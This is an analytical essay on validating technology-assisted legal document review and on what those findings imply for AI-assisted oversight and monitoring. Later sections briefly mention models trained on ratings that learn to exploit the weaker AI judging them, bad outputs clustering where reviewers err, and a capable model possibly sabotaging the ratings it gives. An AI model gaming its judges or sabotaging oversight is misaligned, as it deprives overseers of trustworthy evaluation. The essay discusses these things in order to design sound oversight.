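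Some later agreements address this problem directly. In litigation over the blood-pressure drug valsartan, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey approved a 2019 protocol in which the parties promised to cooperate on disclosing any TAR before using it to narrow the collection. Such a promise requires the parties to give up very little confidentiality, and it lets the other side object while changing the method is still cheap.

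### Who chooses the method

By 2015, Peck considered it settled that a producing party could use TAR. Endo (2018), in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice*, points out that the two mining companies in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* were each worth more than $25 billion. Their agreed protocol covered the make-up of the seed set, the stopping criteria and the validation measures, and it required them to disclose irrelevant seed documents. Because the companies had agreed to this disclosure, Peck did not have to decide whether a court could require it.

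He suggested that the requesting party could check a review in other ways, by looking at an estimate of recall, at gaps in the production and at samples of the documents classed as irrelevant. In the same opinion, he called seed sets less significant under CAL. Both points shifted attention from how a party trains its software to what the review finds.

Guha and colleagues note that both companies in *Rio Tinto* had to produce documents, which gave them symmetric incentives. A company that demanded its opponent's training documents could expect to hand over its own. An individual suing a large employer has few documents to produce, and so has little to offer in return for the employer's disclosure.

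*Hyles v. New York City* (2016) concerned whether the requesting party could choose the search tool. An employee suing the city wanted it to use TAR, but the city preferred keyword search. Peck thought TAR would generally be the better method but refused to order it, on the principle that the party holding the documents is best placed to decide how to search them. A court can therefore accept a search it considers second-best if the search is reasonable. *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as an example of courts declining to require TAR.

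Later disputes followed a similar pattern. In *Livingston v. City of Chicago*, the plaintiffs proposed a stricter validation protocol and objected to applying TAR after a keyword search. According to Guha and colleagues, the judge did not impose the protocol and left the choice to the city.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The most detailed court order on testing results came from US magistrate judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about alleged price-fixing by chicken producers. According to the e-discovery company CloudNine, Gilbert issued the order with Maura Grossman, whom he had appointed as special master to help the parties settle disputes over electronic documents.

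The order did require the parties to disclose how they had prepared the collection, including any file types or email domains they had removed. They also had to disclose technical details of keyword searches, such as whether the search software ignored common words. Guha and colleagues point out that such details can matter for TAR too, although the order did not require the same disclosure there.

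The order's main innovation was the test at the end of the review, from which Grossman and Cormack later adapted their blind stratified sample. The order's sample had 3,000 documents. For a TAR review, 500 came from those the reviewers had marked relevant, 500 from those they had rejected and 2,000 from those the software had excluded. After the blind labelling, the producing party had to give its opponent the labels, an estimate of recall and a copy of every relevant, unprivileged document in the sample that its review had missed.

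This last requirement lets the requesting party see what kinds of documents were missed, as well as the percentage. A recall of 75% may be acceptable if the missed documents are newsletters, but it is alarming if they are messages between two sales directors about prices, and the party can then ask for further targeted searches. A lawyer can read such documents and understand the problem without a technical expert. Irrelevant documents in the sample stay private, but the requesting party has to trust whoever labelled them irrelevant.

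The order applied the same kind of test to manual review and TAR, so a party could not avoid measurement by choosing manual review. It also left the parties to discuss whether the result was good enough. A similar protocol in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* described recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not the only sign of one. The protocol in a case against LG Electronics had a fixed minimum of 75%, which is easier to enforce but does not show which documents are missing.

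A dispute between Epic Games and Apple shows why an opponent may need to see how the test works as well as the final number. Apple had produced about 3.8 million documents, of which 2.2 million were versions of one automatic email about changes to iTunes content. Epic argued that these emails would make the validation meaningless. If Apple's other 1.6 million documents were 57% of the relevant ones of other kinds, there would be about 2.8 million of those in all. Counting the automatic emails as found, overall recall would be

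3.8 / (2.2 + 2.8) = 76%

The review would pass a 75% recall test while missing 43% of the relevant documents other than the automatic emails. The recall figure alone would not have revealed this problem. Epic could raise it only because it had seen the production and was negotiating over the design of the test. The final order excluded any document whose versions made up more than 2% of the collection.

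### Generative review in Schulte v. LinkedIn

In 2026, a federal court for the first time accepted generative AI for final decisions on relevance, according to DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026). LinkedIn Premium subscribers had accused LinkedIn of monopolising a market. LinkedIn planned to filter its files with 25 search strings and then run Relativity's aiR on the results.

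According to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026), LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it had used no seed or training set, that aiR would make the final decisions, and that people would check samples of each type of label. The plaintiffs wanted the court to bar the keyword filter and to have aiR run on all the files of the people whose documents the parties had agreed to search. They also wanted measurements, including elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking aiR's work.

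Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of this. The plaintiffs had never argued that the search strings were too narrow, so she told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days. Removing the filter would have meant processing several terabytes of files from 19 people, two of whom alone had about 800 gigabytes.

Beeler treated the request for measurements as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how an opponent searched rather than the facts of the case. US courts generally allow this only if the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs cited the size of the target population, 204,444 documents. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her finding that this number alone did not justify the request. The parties' order required only that a side disclose that it intended to use TAR, and LinkedIn had done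 that.

The ruling is weak evidence about the quality of aiR. Nobody challenged the tool's use for final decisions, so Beeler did not have to examine its accuracy. The order also does not bind other courts, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out. It mostly concerns process, particularly what the parties had agreed to disclose.

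The standard requires the requesting party to show a deficiency before it can see the measurements, but the party cannot tell from the documents it receives how many others are missing, as Blair and Maron's lawyers discovered. It may still find gaps, for example when an email refers to a report that never arrived or another company produces its copy of a missing message. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, suggests that AI may help requesting parties show such gaps. But these clues point to particular documents, and if nobody mentions a whole category of documents elsewhere, there may be no clues that it is missing.

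WilmerHale advises parties who want measurements to negotiate for them in the protocol beforehand. The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* did so, and agreed to disclose nearly the same measurements that Beeler refused to order in the LinkedIn case. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the two cases. But negotiation works best when both sides want something. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes the LinkedIn ruling as reassuring for producing parties, and a producing party that expects courts to follow that ruling has less reason to agree to further disclosure.

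### Disclose the process or test the outcome

Supporters of disclosing the process start from the searching party's incentives, but they can also argue from timing. A misunderstanding in the training labels or the prompt costs little to correct at the start. If it is found only in the final sample, the producing party may already have paid for months of review.

Endo makes a different case, based on participation. He argues that even an accurate and cheap review may lack legitimacy if the people affected by it cannot understand or question how it works. In his example, an employee has a discrimination claim involving three supervisors, who each handle 100 emails a day and so produce more than 100,000 documents in a year. Predictive coding might make the claim affordable to pursue, but hiring an expert to examine the coding could cost more than the claim is worth. Endo wants courts to weigh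 the effect on participation explicitly, alongside accuracy and cost.

His argument doesn't depend on disclosure raising recall. It also suggests that some disclosures are of little use to ordinary litigants. A page of classifier settings may satisfy a court order without helping the employee, but seeing a readable prompt or a few missed documents would help them.

Lawyers who would let the producing party choose its method answer that the party knows its own files, systems and vocabulary best. Courts did not usually require parties to justify how they organised manual review, so singling out software could discourage parties from using better methods. Toal and colleagues add that the process around the tool, including sampling and validation, made LinkedIn's use of aiR defensible. That may be right, but the ruling left the sampling results undisclosed, so the plaintiffs could not judge how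 well the process had worked. The argument for judging a review by its outcome is much stronger when the other side can see a measurement of it.

Grossman and Cormack know of no empirical evidence that justifies special efforts to choose the "best" training documents or to agree on every label. If parties insist on a method with little evidence behind it, Grossman and Cormack think the parties should spend their time on valid estimates of recall and precision rather than on the mechanics of training.

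The experiments on labelling mistakes mostly support Grossman and Cormack, because inspecting the seed set would not have revealed the relevant documents that reviewers missed in their final decisions. Their argument is weaker where one choice affects the whole review, such as a seed set with almost no relevant documents or a badly worded prompt. They were writing in 2020 about training examples, so their advice does not settle whether parties should see each other's prompts.

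Measurement also requires some disclosure, because the opposing party has to know which sets of documents the sample covers, who labelled it and whether that person worked blind. For traditional TAR, the evidence favours disclosing the design and results of validation over the training documents, because the results cover more kinds of failure and expose fewer private files.

### A protocol that relies less on trust

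The conflict between checking a search and protecting irrelevant documents is partly a mathematical problem. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* offers a solution that uses a trusted third party, such as an email provider or the court:

1. The producing party gives the third party all the documents and marks those it considers relevant.
2. The third party provisionally treats the rest as irrelevant and works out which of them are "critical", as explained below.
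3. It sends the requesting party the documents marked relevant and the critical ones.
4. The requesting party labels these documents, and the court settles any disagreement.
5. The third party also sends any other document that could still be relevant, given the labels now settled.

The protocol assumes that a linear classifier, one that adds up evidence from individual features, could perfectly separate relevant from irrelevant documents. In the simplest case, the documents lie on a single scale, with all the relevant ones above some cut-off.

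Suppose ten documents are ranked so that every relevant one is above every irrelevant one, and the top five are relevant. An honest producing party marks those five. The sixth is critical because it is the only other document that could be relevant on its own without breaking that order. The requesting party reads the top six and confirms that the sixth is irrelevant. The four below it must then be irrelevant too, so the producing party doesn't need to reveal them.

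If the producing party marks only the top three as relevant, the fourth becomes critical. The requesting party reads it and labels it relevant, and the court agrees. No document now has a confirmed irrelevant label to rule out the remaining six, so the third party sends all ten. By trying to hide two relevant documents, the producing party has revealed five irrelevant ones instead of one.

The same proof applies to real documents, which have thousands of features instead of one scale. The requesting party receives every relevant document. An honest producing party reveals the fewest irrelevant documents that any fully reliable protocol would allow, and honesty is its best strategy for revealing as little as possible. A computer can do the calculations in a reasonable time.

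For a large collection, the parties can apply the protocol to a sample. The requesting party trains a classifier on the documents it receives, and the third party runs it on the whole collection. With a support vector machine, the result is the same as if one honest party had labelled the entire sample. This does not guarantee perfect recall, because even an honestly trained classifier can miss relevant documents outside its sample.

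The assumptions are demanding. The producing party must give the third party everything, including documents it left out of its own search. Both sides must be able to recognise relevance, but competent reviewers often disagree, and the court would have to settle each dispute. If no linear classifier fits the producing party's labels, the third party sends the requesting party all the documents, so the producing party could lose all its privacy through an honest mistake.

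### Allowing for mistakes

Dong and colleagues' 2024 protocol drops the assumption of perfect separation and works with CAL. In each round, the software selects 1,000 unread documents and the producing party labels them. The third party finds the cut-off score that best fits these labels. It sends the requesting party every document that is labelled relevant or scores above the cut-off, then samples the rest, concentrating on those just below the cut-off.

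In the stricter of two versions, the chance of sending the *i*-th document below the cut-off that the producing party labelled irrelevant is

*p*ᵢ = min(1, *c*/*i*), where *c* = (2 + 2*e*/*k*) ln(1/*δ*)

Here *e* is the number of labels that the best cut-off gets wrong, *k* sets how much error the protocol tolerates, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The experiments used *k* = 1 and *δ* = 0.01. If the cut-off fits the labels perfectly, *c* is about 9.2. The third party then always sends the first nine documents below the cut-off, and sends the hundredth with a probability of about 9%. If 900 documents fall below the cut-off, the requesting party would see about 51 of them on average. If the cut-off gets five labels wrong, that average rises to about 209, so ambiguous documents make the check much more intrusive.

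If the requesting party finds a relevant document among these and the court agrees, the third party reveals the whole batch. Dong and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least 1 − *δ*, recall within a batch is at least

1 − (*e** + *k* − 1)/*N*

where *N* is the number of relevant documents in the batch and *e** is the number of documents that the best cut-off would misplace if every label were correct. With 100 relevant documents and five misplaced ones, the guarantee is 95% recall. It covers one batch at a time, and there is no proof for a whole CAL review.

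Dong and colleagues ran 30 rounds on each of Matters 201 and 202, the TREC requests used in the 2014 simulations. In their baseline, the requesting party saw everything the producing party had reviewed. The strict version had the same recall as the baseline and revealed up to 50% fewer irrelevant documents. The more tolerant version requires only the best cut-off from the producing party, not a correct label for every document. It revealed up to 75% fewer irrelevant documents than the baseline, but its recall was up to 10% lower.

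These savings look smaller compared with ordinary practice, in which reviewers remove most irrelevant documents before production. Matter 201 had 2,154 relevant documents, so at least 27,846 of 30,000 reviewed documents must be irrelevant. Even a 75% saving would leave the opponent with about 7,000 of them. Few companies would accept that willingly, although a court might consider it where trust had already broken down.

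The simulated producing party was also honest, so checking it could not recover hidden documents. The experiment measured the burden of the protection but not its benefit. The case for disclosure therefore rests mainly on incentives, court rulings and theory, not on a measured gain in recall. Researchers could test whether disclosure improves recall by giving similar teams the same requests and documents and telling only some of them that an opponent would see their validation results.

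## How far the legal findings apply to AI-assisted oversight elsewhere

The lessons of legal review reach other kinds of oversight through an argument by analogy:

1. Legal document review and AI-assisted oversight share a structure, in which a few people use software to check more material than they could check alone.
2. In legal review, the same classifier gave very different results under different workflows.
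3. Therefore, in AI-assisted oversight too, a tool's own score is not enough to show that the whole process works.

There is strong evidence that the workflow matters in legal review. In Cormack and Grossman's 2014 simulations, changing the training protocol could multiply the amount of reading several times, and in the opioid litigation, the contract lawyers' rejections lowered recall by about 30 points with either tool. But protocols differed little where relevant documents were common, and the Irish lawsuit showed that products can also differ greatly. The legal evidence is therefore a reason to evaluate the workflow along with the tool.

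AI oversight only partly shares the structure of legal document review. It can mean searching millions of logged conversations for a few harmful ones, which closely resembles a document search. It can also mean judging, with an AI assistant's help, whether a single answer is correct. That task involves no search, so the findings about training protocols don't directly apply to it. The closest legal equivalent is a reviewer's decision on a document that the software has already selected.

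Most experiments on assisted judgment outside law concern the second task. Several test the argument's conclusion directly by keeping the AI the same and changing how people use it.

### One fact-checker, shown in different ways

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test at Google DeepMind, part of research on "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems more capable than their supervisors. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate.

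The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave it.

The AI fact-checker alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Paid online raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. Combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with people deciding only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these same sentences, so the 89.3% figure may be slightly too high.

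They then compared ten groups averaging 72 raters each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, accuracy rose significantly only when raters saw the search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdicts.

Raters who saw the AI's search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. But they did significantly worse than raters without help where the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the search results and evidence gained less where the AI was right, scoring 79.3%, but did no worse than raters without help where it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

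In a larger run with the evidence display, the raters' majority vote reached 84.5% accuracy on the difficult sentences. That raised the accuracy of the whole process to 91.3%, with 29% fewer mistakes than the AI made alone. Practice probably explains some of the gain, because people from the earlier runs could take part again. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and combining their votes with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the evidence display no longer helped significantly, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. A display tested on beginners may therefore not suit the same people once they have experience.

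The choice of arrangement changed overall accuracy by less than four points, far less than the largest effects in legal review. One reason is that the AI decided 85% of the sentences by itself.

### Help that makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied tasks closer to AI oversight, such as recognising a dangerous plan by an AI agent or a deceptive answer. They collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items and treated the most common answer among three raters as a committee's decision.

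Without help, committees were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. They often failed on different items. Committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly moved, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. The committees' ability to correct the AI fell sharply, however:

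| Committee accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Committees correctly judged about 500 of the items Sonnet got wrong when they worked without help, but only about 280 with Sonnet's help. They became more accurate on the items Sonnet got right, which is why the loss didn't show in the average. On detailed plans that were unsafe, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. If the purpose of a human check is to catch the AI's mistakes, these figures matter more than overall accuracy.

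Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. On some factual questions, the assistants lacked the web search the models had used when tested alone, so raters may have received worse advice than the models' scores suggest. The pattern is still consistent with the Google DeepMind results, where the AI's verdicts and reasoning led raters to repeat its mistakes.

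The study gives less support to using confidence to combine answers from people and AI. It tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and set-up. Even with the best rule for each, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources. The method worked at Google DeepMind because the fact-checker's confidence closely tracked its accuracy. A team that copies the arrangement for a different task or model can't assume that confidence will track accuracy as closely.

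### Two debaters or one adviser

Other research changes the AI's role. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one copy argues for a single answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 sessions with a single adviser.

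The comparison puts the adviser at a disadvantage because the researchers assigned it a side at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Their breakdown of the sessions implies that judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would match the debate's. Many current models would be right more often than that on such claims, so the result is weak evidence about whether debate is better than an adviser giving its own best answer.

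*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while those with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the adviser again argued for an assigned answer.

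In the same experiments, the researchers also grouped people who had read the debates and weighted their votes by confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting the groups discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further. When AI models replaced the human judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

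*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic adviser. Its 192 participants questioned a chatbot about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Their scores rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the chatbot gave.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. An exploratory analysis found that these participants were more accurate where the model was wrong. Reading both sides made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, which protects them from its mistakes but also leads them to reject some of its correct answers. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the model is wrong and how much each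 mistake matters.

The benefit of an extra step can also depend on the models that carry it out. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added an AI critic to a process in which a weaker AI judged a stronger one's answers. Scores rose by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and did not change significantly for the other two. The critic helped only where it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that an improvement can depend on the tool and the workflow together, in which case neither should get sole credit.

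### What the wider literature adds

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to beat both only where people alone did better than the AI alone.

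Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 comparisons had measured the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, with only small human checks on their work. Even so, the same pattern has now appeared in two largely separate bodies of research. Where the AI alone performs better than the person alone, its score will usually overstate what the person achieves with it.

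Results varied widely around these averages, and how people and AI divided the work explains some of the variation. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the studies in the 2024 review, found that AI explanations were associated with better joint results when people learned afterwards whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they did not. Contract lawyers doing a review and people rating AI outputs online for an hour seldom get this feedback.

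Some workflow changes make little difference. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians the same customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion before forming their own scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who consulted it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87%.

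The physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. An earlier experiment with X-rays, *Who Goes First?* (2022), suggests why neither order is clearly best. People who saw the AI's findings at the start tended to follow them even when the findings were wrong, while those who saw them only after making a provisional decision rarely changed their minds.

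### One mammography system, several reading arrangements

Breast screening offers a comparison from routine professional work. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram and recall a woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. Karolinska Institutet (2023), a Swedish medical university, reported results for one AI system in three arrangements, using mammograms from more than 55,500 women at a Stockholm hospital. The recall rates in the table come from a review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

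| Readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 2.80% |
| The AI alone | 246 | 1.55% |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 3.1% |

The number of cancers found varied by only 9% between the AI arrangements, but the recall rate varied twofold. The AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists and recalled about 770 fewer women. The best arrangement depends on how a screening programme weighs missed cancers against unnecessary tests, so it can't be chosen from the system's score alone.

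*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a British study, shows more clearly how people can undo a tool's advantage. It used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres to compare reading by two humans with reading by one human and a Google AI system. Pairs of specialists then settled the disputed cases, a step called arbitration. The researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including many that nobody had seen at screening, so even good readers catch only about half of them.

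Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 65.4% of the cancers in the arrangement with AI, compared with 55.7% in the one with two people. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% and 48.0%, so the lead fell from almost ten points to about one. The specialists had overruled the AI in the cases of 93 women who had cancer, much as the contract lawyers in the opioid litigation rejected relevant documents that the software had found.

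Many of these decisions were defensible. The researchers knew the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. Arbitration spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, so removing it would have been a poor remedy. But arbitrators might have upheld more of the correct recalls if the AI had given them better evidence of what it had found.

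The two centres had different rules for arbitration. One sent only disagreements to arbitration, and replacing a human reader with the AI increased its arbitrations by 142%. The other already sent every recall to arbitration, and its arbitrations rose by 22%. The share of cancers found was nearly the same at both centres, so the local rule affected workload much more than cancer detection.

The Google system had also done well when tested alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, it found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. A hospital that bought it because of that score would have expected a much larger gain than the one that remained after arbitration. The same researchers had to reset the system's cut-off when they ran it on live cases at 12 sites, because the images differed too much from the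 earlier ones.

### Outputs that adapt to the reviewer

These results support the argument's conclusion without relying on the analogy to legal review, although most of the effects are smaller than those in the 2014 simulations. The argument still depends on the analogy for anything the experiments did not test, such as how to search a large collection of AI outputs, and in those cases several differences between the two settings matter.

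In legal review, the author of an old email may have used a euphemism, but did not choose it in response to the reviewer's habits. Developers, by contrast, often train AI models on ratings from the people or AIs that judge their answers. This training favours whatever earns a high rating, including answers that only look right. Carro and colleagues describe research in which training through debate made models better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the weaker AI that judged them. They also cite research in which debate training led to less of this exploitation than a standard method did.

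This difference strengthens the case against relying on a tool's score, because a checker tested on last year's outputs may do worse on outputs from a model trained to pass it. The legal finding that scattered labelling mistakes do a classifier little harm is also less reassuring here. If a model learns which mistakes its reviewers tend to make, its bad outputs will cluster where those mistakes occur. A workflow validated on fixed documents therefore needs to be tested again on outputs from a model trained against it.

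### No opponent waiting for the results

In a lawsuit, the opposing party wants the missing documents and can ask a judge to intervene. When a company checks its own AI system, often no outsider has both a reason to find fault and a right to object. Errors in the workflow can then last longer, which makes a good score for the tool even weaker evidence that the process works. Legal arrangements that rely on an adversary may also achieve less if the recipient has no interest in complaining. One example is handing over the relevant documents that a validation sample shows the review missed.

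The difference also helps oversight, because an AI developer, unlike a party to a lawsuit, may want to find its system's faults before its customers do. It can also repeat the same test and let several teams examine everything without exposing private files to an opponent. This helps less if the developer would lose money or miss a release date by finding a serious fault, because it is then in much the same position as the producing party.

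Disclosure can help even when there is no opposing party. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) told second readers in half the cases whether a person or an AI had read the mammogram first. Second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's mistakes when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. The effect is modest and comes from only four second readers, but disclosure takes almost no effort.

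### Failures rarer than relevant emails

Relevant documents made up 0.25% to 4% of the collections in the 2014 simulations, and breast cancer appears in about 0.5% of screenings. The worst failures of an AI system may be far rarer. Suppose ten outputs in ten million are dangerous, and a monitoring tool catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. The tool is 99% accurate, but reviewers would face about 100,000 false alarms. Reading them at 50 an hour would take 2,000 hours, and the reviewers would have to stay alert enough to recognise the nine dangerous outputs among them.

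When failures are rare, an average score is therefore less informative, and what reviewers do with the alarms matters more. The whole process is also harder to validate. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes a random sample of about three million outputs with no failures.

The legal findings on training protocols carry over less well. Continuous active learning needs good examples to start from, and an overseer looking for a failure that has never happened has no real ones. Invented examples may help, but a classifier trained on them could miss a real failure that looks different. The experiments on assisted judgment don't fill this gap, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models made many mistakes. Their raters got far more practice with errors than someone watching for a one-in-a-million event would.

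### Models that need less steering

More capable models weaken the case for adding people to the process. In the TREC exercises, an automatic baseline already matched or beat expert searchers. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had outscored both people alone and the chatbot alone. They concluded that the participants probably gained by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models come to know more than the people checking them. Newer models are also more capable than most of those in these experiments, so a human step that added a few points then may now add nothing or do harm.

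Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary for other reasons. Human values change, so people need to check an AI's predictions of what they want, and a sufficiently capable model might sabotage the ratings it is supposed to give. Neither reason means that a person should review every item.

Taking people out of individual decisions is itself a change of workflow. Someone still has to define what counts as a failure, set the cut-off, decide which outputs the tool examines and notice when the material has changed. If a tool became almost perfect on the material it had to check, its score would come close to describing the quality of the whole process. But the score would have to be measured on that material, and someone other than the tool would have to establish the right answers.

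## How to specify, audit and credit an oversight process

Suppose a supplier offers a company "a classifier with 95% recall" to check its customer-service AI's conversations. That description leaves out which conversations the supplier tested, who decided which of them were harmful, and what happens after an alarm. If the company's staff uphold only three-quarters of the correct alarms, the process will catch about 71% of the harmful conversations (95% × 75%), even if the supplier's figure is right.

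### What a specification has to fix

A specification describes an oversight process in enough detail for someone else to repeat it and test it. An invented one for the customer-service example might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every conversation on the website and in the app, with no prior filtering |
| Tool | Classifier version 3.2, with an alarm at scores of 0.6 or more |
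| Prompt | Text of 12 February, attached in full |
| Reviewers | Four employees who have each labelled 200 practice conversations and seen the correct answers; they see the conversation but not the score |
| Final say | One reviewer decides, but a colleague rechecks every rejected alarm with a score above 0.9 |
| Stopping rule | Reviewers read every alarm within 24 hours |
| Measurement | Every three months, an outside auditor draws random samples of upheld alarms, rejected alarms and conversations without an alarm, and an expert labels them blind |
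| Latest result | Recall of the whole process: 71% (95% interval 62–79%) |
| New test needed | After any change to the classifier, prompt, cut-off, review instructions or customer-service AI |

Evidence from legal review supports including these entries. The version and settings matter because suppliers change their products, as the Irish vendor did when it altered its queue after the test. A new prompt can shift recall by several points even with the same model, so the specification should include the prompt's full text. Who has the final say may matter most, since a description of the software alone would not have revealed the contract lawyers' rejections in the opioid litigation.

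The stopping rule and the measurement method are easier to overlook. The manual teams in TREC's 2016 exercise would have stopped well short of the recall they eventually reached. The Irish elusion tests usually gave higher recall estimates than blind samples of the same reviews.

Ahmadia and colleagues advise legal teams to write their validation plan before a review begins, because many disputes arise when the parties haven't agreed on what "done" means. They also advise caution about promising a particular recall figure, since collections vary and nobody knows in advance how hard one will be to review. If the parties set a figure, they can also agree on a procedure for changing it. The team should then record the original target and the reason for any change, because otherwise it could lower the target just to cover a bad result.

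### What current law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight mainly in Articles 14 and 26, which cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

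The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Otherwise, they can largely organise the work as they like.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Systems already in use by then generally come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must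 comply by 2 August 2030.

The two articles cover some of what a good specification should include, particularly who judges and whether that person can overrule the system. Neither sets a measure of how often people catch the system's mistakes. A deployer could therefore appoint trained staff with full authority to override the AI and never learn that the staff repeat most of its errors.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment supports this concern, because how often raters repeated the AI's mistakes depended on what the display showed them. The experiment didn't test warnings about bias, so it doesn't show that awareness of the bias is useless.

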